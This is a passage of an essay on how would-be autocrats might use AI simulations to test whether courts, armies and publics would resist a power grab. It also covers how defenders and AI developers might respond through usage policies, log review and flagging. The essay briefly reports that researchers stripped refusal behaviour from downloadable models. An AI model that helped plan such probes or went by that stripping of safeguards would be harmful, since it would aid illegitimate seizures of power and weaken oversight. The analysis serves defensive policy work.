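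Combining simulation with real probes is worth about 32 to him, compared with 25 for either alone. In 100 situations he makes 55 probes, attempts the decisive move about 44 times and fails 3 times. Without the simulator he would make 100 probes, attempt the move 66 times and fail 12 times. Restrainers would see fewer probes, but each would be a more serious warning, because a decisive move would follow 79 per cent of them instead of 66 per cent.

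In this example, if a probe costs 5, the simulator replaces it only when the simulator is right at least 86 per cent of the time. A favourable forecast then makes the leader so confident that further information is not worth the cost of a probe. If a probe costs 15, the threshold falls to 77 per cent. If a probe costs 5 and the simulator is right less than about 66 per cent of the time, the leader gains nothing by consulting it, because he will probe whatever it forecasts.

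A leader could also use a simulation to interpret a reaction he has already seen. Suppose a court says nothing after he ignores its order. He would learn very little from the silence if simulated judges who would firmly oppose a cancelled election also let the ignored order pass, but much more if nearly all of them objected. He could also check the simulator against the real reaction, so a leader who had invested in one might make extra probes to improve it.

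The benefit shrinks if the simulator and the probe make the same mistakes. A judge who is saving her authority for an important case may let a small breach pass and say nothing in public that would reveal her plans. The simulator and the probe would then both make her look weak. A power-seeker who treated these results as independent evidence would be overconfident.

### More attempts, more successes or fewer failures

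Whether simulation makes decisive moves less risky for the power-seeker is a separate question from whether it makes them more common. The table compares the possibilities in 100 situations, assuming he always acts on his test results.

| Test | Prior 0.6: attempts | Successes | Failures | Prior 0.8: attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
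| Probe | 66 | 54 | 12 | 78 | 72 | 6 |
| Simulator, right 50% of the time | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Simulator, right 75% of the time | 55 | 45 | 10 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Simulator, right 90% of the time | 58 | 54 | 4 | 74 | 72 | 2 |

A leader with a prior of 0.6 who would otherwise have done nothing makes more attempts with any simulator he trusts. Even a simulator no better than a coin toss leads to 50 attempts, of which 30 succeed. Greater accuracy mainly turns failures into successes. The poor quality of today's simulations is therefore not reassuring, because a bad forecast can persuade a hesitant leader to act.

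A leader who would otherwise have probed gets the same number of successes from fewer attempts if he uses a simulator that is right 90 per cent of the time. His risk of failure in each attempt falls from 18 per cent to 7 per cent. A confident leader, with a prior of 0.8, makes fewer attempts and has fewer successes with any of the tests than with none.

The table leaves out leaders who have never considered a decisive move. Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if a clear opening arose. A forecast that the courts and army would give way might look like such an opening to someone who had asked about them for an ordinary political reason. Nobody knows how many leaders are like this, so it is impossible to say whether accurate simulation would increase or reduce the number of attempts.

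### When the defenders have the same models

Davidson argued that AI would give a leader a large strategic advantage if the leader could deny similar AI to his opponents. If courts, legislators and civil society groups could run the same simulation, they might discover beforehand that they were too weak to stop him, for example because nobody had told the payroll office to follow court orders. They might then have time to fix the problem.

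If they repaired half of the weak oppositions in the worked example, 30 in 100 would be weak instead of 60. A simulator would then be worth following only if it were right more than about 82 per cent of the time. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, he would make 34 attempts instead of 58, and 27 would succeed instead of 54. Failures would rise from 4 to 7, because more of his attempts would meet a strong opposition.

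The defenders could also give up if they learn that they are weak. In Fearon's 1995 model, nobody fights without private information, because the weaker side concedes. A union leader who sees a forecast that a general strike will fail may decide not to call one, as the German unions decided in 1932. If she would have called the strike when unsure of the result, and it might have encouraged others, the accurate forecast has made the constitution easier to overthrow.

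Forecasts that many people see can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten commanders all consider an order unlawful and consult the same model. Most will probably refuse if it predicts that most will refuse, and obey if it predicts that most will obey. Whoever controls the model could therefore influence the outcome by choosing the forecast, which is why the hacked adviser in Forethought's scenario is so dangerous.

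Access is unlikely to be equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar emphasises that governments hold data that other people don't. A president might have police reports and personnel files, while his opponents had only published polls. But his opponents already have some of the private information he is trying to reconstruct. A judge can usually say how she would rule on a cancelled election, so she mainly needs help predicting what officers, editors and other judges would do. Forethought recommends sharing AI's strategic abilities widely for similar reasons, but Hadshar points out that a tool that helps people coordinate could also help those planning a coup.

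Defenders who knew that a leader relied on a simulator could also try to influence its predictions. A court might be firm in minor cases partly so that the model would predict firmness in major ones. The leader would then have to decide whether the court really would be firm in a major case, and he might have to defy one of its orders to find out.

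## How courts, media, publics and AI developers can respond

When a president ignores a court order, the judge has to decide how to respond before she knows why he did it. She can let it pass. She can respond proportionately, for example by fining the official who failed to carry it out. Or she can escalate by accusing the president of attacking the constitution and calling for his removal. Editors, party colleagues and members of the public face a similar choice.

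Letting it pass saves her authority for a more important case and avoids a fight over what may have been a clerical mistake. But if the president was testing her, silence will encourage him, whereas resistance may lead him to give up, as in the earlier worked example. A forceful response is the most visible, but if he meant no harm, fewer people will believe her next time. Cleary and Öztürk describe both mistakes in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* An opposition that wrongly dismisses a threat may later regret not taking a stand, and one that wrongly sees a threat may waste scarce resources or provoke the leader into going further.

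How sure the judge needs to be depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose that missing a real test would do four times as much harm as fining someone over an innocent delay. If a fine would be enough to deal with a real test, it is worth imposing whenever the chance of a test is above 20 per cent. If mistakenly calling for the president's removal would do twice as much harm as missing a real test, the judge should be more than 67 per cent sure before calling for it. The signs described earlier will often justify a fine but seldom a call for removal.

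Some proportionate responses don't require judging motive. The judge can enforce her order because it is binding, whether the president was testing her or his staff lost the paperwork. An editor can report that the official is still out of work without alleging a plot.

### Alarms that people may not believe

A judge or opposition leader who raises the alarm usually needs other people to act on it. In Miller's (2021) model, an opposition leader with imperfect evidence of subversion can call on the public to protest. Grillo and colleagues explain that she has a motive to "cry wolf" because she replaces the incumbent if the protest brings him down.

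Suppose incumbents subvert democracy in 20 cases out of 100, and an observer's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. If she raises the alarm only when the evidence points to subversion, she will raise it 32 times and be right 16 times. If she also raises it in half of the other cases, she will raise it 66 times and be right only 18 times.

Miller finds that incumbents refrain from power grabs only when elections are competitive. An incumbent who is almost certain to lose grabs power because he has no other way to stay in office. When an incumbent is almost certain to win, the opposition calls for protests too often, and he responds by subverting democracy more often. A public that is readier to defend democracy can make it less stable, because the opposition is then more tempted to raise false alarms. This argument depends on the opposition leader gaining office from the protest. Judges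 and election observers don't gain office that way, so people have more reason to believe their warnings.

Jelnov and Senkov consider measures that might be justified, such as restrictions that a government says it needs in an emergency. The opposition knows whether the emergency is real, but the public does not, and a protest succeeds only if the public joins it. A moderate opposition weighs the circumstances, while a radical one protests against every restriction.

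Suppose the right measures in a real emergency are worth 2 to citizens and a dictatorship would cost them 10. If the chance that the leader is a would-be dictator is below 20 per cent, citizens would rather keep emergency restrictions than overturn them. An opposition that everyone knows to be moderate can then protect them well. It protests only when there is no emergency, so a protest shows that the leader has imposed restrictions without one, and the public joins in. Knowing this, even a would-be dictator imposes restrictions only in real emergencies. But if the opposition might be radical, a protest no longer proves that there is no emergency. The public then stays at home, and a would-be dictator can impose restrictions whether or not there is an emergency.

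Above 20 per cent, citizens would rather stop the restrictions even in a real emergency, and they will join a protest whoever calls it. A radical opposition can then help them, because moderates may decide that a protest is not worth starting. If the right measures in an emergency are worth 2 to the leader and he loses a further 3 when protesters overturn them, he will avoid restrictions once the chance of a radical opposition exceeds 40 per cent. The country then goes without measures it may need, but citizens in the model prefer this to the risk of dictatorship.

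Jelnov and Senkov apply the model to two real protests. In April 2001, the state-owned company Gazprom took control of NTV, Russia's main independent television channel, after a dispute over debt. Vladimir Putin, who had been president for little more than a year, described the takeover as a commercial matter. Many Russians distrusted the liberal politicians who led the protests, which drew only 5,000 to 10,000 people. In Ukraine in 2013, by contrast, many people already suspected President Viktor Yanukovych of authoritarian aims, and hundreds of thousands joined protests in Kyiv even though his opponents plainly wanted to replace him.

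The model fits these cases partly because Jelnov and Senkov chose the probabilities after they knew the outcomes. In Kyiv, thousands of people protested before the opposition parties organised anything, and police violence brought out many more. Citizens in the model lose nothing by joining a protest, which was certainly not true in Kyiv. Still, the comparison suggests why an opposition that has objected to everything may struggle to stop a new leader's first abuse.

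People may also doubt the motives of courts, newspapers and election monitors. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer, 2026) describes a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which a watchdog may be fair or hostile to the leader. A fair watchdog wants people to believe its criticism, so it waits for strong evidence and rarely criticises, while a hostile one criticises whenever it can. As fair watchdogs become more cautious, any criticism people hear is more likely to come from a hostile one, which Gulotty and Luo call the fake news effect.

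The table gives an invented example in which one suspicious act in ten is a real attack on democracy, one watchdog in ten is hostile, and hostile watchdogs criticise every suspicious act.

| Fair watchdogs' standard | Share of suspicious acts they criticise | Share of their criticisms that are right | Chance that a given critic is hostile | Chance that a criticised act is a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
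| Lax | 40% | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| Middling | 12% | 70% | 48% | 41% |
| Strict | 5% | 90% | 69% | 35% |

Fair watchdogs criticise most accurately under the strict standard, but criticism persuades the public most under the middling one. Suppose voters would abandon a leader they otherwise like only if they thought an attack on democracy was at least 40 per cent likely. Only criticism under the middling standard would then lead them to do so.

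Public trust can also sustain itself. If people act on criticism, a leader avoids even harmless acts that look suspicious. Luo's example of such an act is Donald Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore. The acts that watchdogs still find are then mostly real abuses, so people are right to act. If people ignore criticism, the leader stops avoiding acts that merely look suspicious, and criticism becomes harder to interpret. In the model, the public learns only that someone has criticised the leader. A newspaper may avoid part of this problem by publishing its evidence, such as a court order the leader ignored, so that readers don't have to trust the editor.

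### Opposing an act or removing the leader

Most evidence about what follows different kinds of resistance comes from case studies. Cleary and Öztürk compare five countries in which an elected outsider or new party began weakening the checks on executive power. They call resistance *moderate* if it aims to stop a particular act, as when people protest against a decree, and *radical* if it aims to remove the leader without an election, as when protesters ask the army to depose the president.

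| Country and leader | How the opposition behaved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez | Moderate at first, then tried to remove him from 2002 | He established authoritarian rule |
| Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | Moderate until 2007, then attempts to remove him in 2008 and 2016 | He established authoritarian rule |
| Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra | Moderate until 2005, then tried to force him out | The army deposed him in 2006 |
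| Ecuador, Rafael Correa | Moderate throughout | He left office in 2017 and his successor restored some checks |
| Bolivia, Evo Morales | Mostly moderate until 2019 | He resigned in 2019 after the army suggested it |

Turkey's chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court in 2008 to ban Erdoğan's governing party and its leaders for undermining secularism. The court cut the party's public funding but did not ban it. When rumours of a second case spread in 2010, the party proposed the judicial changes that voters approved in that year's referendum. Many liberals and European Union officials supported the changes because they thought the judges had overstepped their authority. Cleary and Öztürk accept that Erdoğan might have tried to control the courts anyway, but doubt he could have built such a broad coalition without the case against his party.

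The attempted coup of July 2016 helped Erdoğan more. The opposition parties condemned it, and his approval rose to 68 per cent. His government expelled about 100,000 people from the civil service, the army and the courts, and the following April voters narrowly approved a powerful presidency.

Ecuador's opposition was more careful. Correa packed courts, prosecuted journalists and had Congress abolish term limits. His opponents went to court, contested elections on unfair terms and protested against his policies. When part of a crowd shouted for Correa to go, Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil, replied that they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa was losing support by then and did not stand in 2017. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, unexpectedly broke with him and backed the return of term limits.

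These cases support a warning against irregular removal, but they can't show how much of the difference in outcomes it caused. Oppositions may turn radical because the leader has already become more dangerous, in which case democracy might have broken down whatever they did. Ecuador's opposition also had some luck, since an economic boom ended in 2014 and Moreno changed sides. Cleary and Öztürk thought Bolivia was unlikely to return to democratic institutions in late 2020, but an election that October returned Morales's party to government.

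Whether an opposition stays moderate also depends on having an election worth waiting for. Cleary and Öztürk expect oppositions to turn radical most often after a leader wins a second time, when he has already weakened his rivals and another full term looks unbearable to them. A president who postpones the election removes the opposition's main reason to wait.

A moderate response in this sense can still be very firm. A judge who fines a ministry every day until it obeys her order is still opposing only one act. Removing a leader before an election can also follow regular procedures. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024. The National Assembly voted against it within hours and impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. But he had attempted a decisive move in public, so his opponents did not have to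 guess whether he was a threat.

### Making the leader take the next step

A small encroachment is awkward to resist because, once it has happened, the defender has to start the fight. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass advises governments to arrange their defences so that the aggressor has to decide whether to escalate.

In Maass's model, a defender responds only if it expects the response to prevent more harm to it than the response causes. Suppose that an ignored order does a court 2 units of harm, that the court expects it to lead to another 10, and that enforcement has an even chance of preventing both. The court can then expect enforcement to prevent 6 units of harm, which is more than the 3 units that a dispute over enforcement would cause it. A court that considers only the present order would expect to prevent 1 unit, and might let the matter go to avoid the dispute.

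Maass recommends making retaliation easier and quick, irreversible gains harder. A legislature could apply this to the dismissed official by requiring the payroll office to pay anyone a court has reinstated, unless the president forbids it in a signed and published order. The president could then no longer defy the court by doing nothing and blaming a clerk. To stop the payments, he would have to openly violate the ruling in his own name, which would also make it easier for other restrainers to agree on what had happened.

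Maass also favours a range of limited penalties over a single extreme threat, because an aggressor will doubt that anyone would start a war over something minor. A president may similarly doubt that a legislature would impeach him over one official. He might take the legislature more seriously if it threatened to delay the ministry's budget or question the minister in public.

This approach has limits in domestic politics. A president with a parliamentary majority can repeal the payroll rule, though he would have to do so openly. Defenders may also neglect such precautions until it is too late, because small encroachments tend to affect things few people think worth defending.

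### Showing strength or keeping it uncertain

If strong oppositions reacted more reliably to probes, they would prevent some failed coups, which can be bloody, but no successful ones. In the worked example, strong oppositions let a probe pass 30 per cent of the time, and the prior probability that the opposition is weak is 0.6. The president then makes 66 attempts in 100 situations, and 12 of them fail. If strong oppositions let only 10 per cent of probes pass, the president would make 58 attempts and 4 would fail. The other 54 would still succeed, because the opposition is weak in those cases.

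If weak oppositions reacted as often as strong ones, the president would learn nothing from a probe. As the worked example showed, this uncertainty would deter a hesitant president, but a confident one would make the decisive move anyway. Defenders rarely know which kind of president they face, and weak oppositions may not be able to keep reacting as often as strong ones.

Published opinion polls raise the same difficulty. A poll could encourage a president to postpone an election if it finds that most people would accept the delay, but he may drop the idea if it finds that they would strike. A president can usually commission his own polls, though, so keeping results secret mainly deprives everyone else of them. Where people hide their opposition because they expect few others to speak out, as in Kuran's theory, a published poll could correct that expectation, provided they answered honestly.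 Publishing only the results that favoured the defenders would soon stop helping them, because the president would learn to take the absence of a published poll as a sign that opposition was weak.

Court rulings can help restrainers agree on what counts as a violation, as in Weingast's account of coordination. For example, a court could rule in advance that any election delay without parliament's consent is void. But a precise rule also lets a president see how close to the line he can safely go.

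Institutions can reduce the danger by publishing the rules and keeping individual intentions private. A court can state what would be illegal without revealing which penalties it would impose. An army can teach all its officers to refuse unlawful orders, but if it published a list of those who had promised to refuse, the president would know whom to dismiss. None of the studies discussed here measures whether published polls or advance rulings have deterred leaders, so the case for this approach rests on theory.

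### Rules for AI developers and governments

If a president can test his plans on simulated judges and officers instead of real ones, courts and newspapers may have nothing to respond to. The company that supplies the model, or officials who work with it, may be the only ones who can see what he is doing.

Forethought recommends limiting governments' use of advanced AI to legitimate state functions, under the supervision of several independent groups. Government systems "should not serve partisan interests" or strengthen ruling officials' hold on power. Under such a rule, a health ministry could simulate responses to a vaccination campaign, but the president's staff could not use the state's computers and personnel files to predict which officers would accept a cancelled election. Many requests would fall between these cases. For example, a government may reasonably want to know whether a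 pension reform would cause strikes, but the answer would also help its party.

Developers have set this limit differently. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and interference in elections. Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying material with narrower restrictions on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. A private simulation of how judges would react to a postponed election does not clearly fall under any of these restrictions, since it sends no message to anyone.

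Anthropic addresses seizures of power more directly in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is meant to consider whether someone is gaining power fairly or by getting round constitutional limits, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping a president ignore one reinstatement order would fall far short of the absolute prohibition, so Claude would have to judge whether to help. The president could also leave out his purpose and ask only how people would react.

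People with very different aims can ask an AI the same question. An election commission might ask how the public would respond to a six-month election delay if floods have destroyed polling stations. An opposition party that fears a coup might ask the same thing, as might a novelist writing about one. Refusing all of them would hinder legitimate planning and leave people trying to prevent a coup less prepared.

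Forethought recognises that some misuse of AI looks much like legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that developers keep logs and review them later in light of each user's role and duties. One question about a postponed election is unremarkable, but it would be much more suspicious if a user ran hundreds of simulations, varying the date and the excuse to find the version that the fewest officers would resist, especially if the simulations drew on confidential files.

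Reviewers would still face many false alarms. Suppose a million people run political simulations and 100 of them are planning to seize power. An automatic filter that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 planners and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A developer could use these flags to decide which logs a person should read, but reporting every flagged user to the authorities would be foolish.

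The authorities may also be a threat. A president who obtained the logs of an opposition party's simulations could discover its fears and plans, including things he could not learn from his own simulations. Developers would need to protect these records from governments and from their own executives. Forethought would prefer that several independent groups can see how people use the most powerful systems. It also wants those systems to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup, which would restore some of the warning that is lost when simulations are private.

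None of this works well for models that people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer sees no logs. Several of the opinion studies described earlier used such models. Ku and colleagues removed the tendency to refuse from three of them, and a government with modest technical staff could do the same. Forethought's proposals mainly concern future systems much more capable than today's, which fewer organisations might be able to run. But a power-seeker who only wants a rough forecast could use an older model.

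Forethought's proposal to share AI's strategic abilities widely also covers systems too dangerous to release publicly. Their developers would still give access to auditors, their own staff and board, and representatives of every political party. A leader who controlled a developer could withdraw that access, so Forethought suggests writing such protections into contracts and laws before anyone has a strong reason to remove them.
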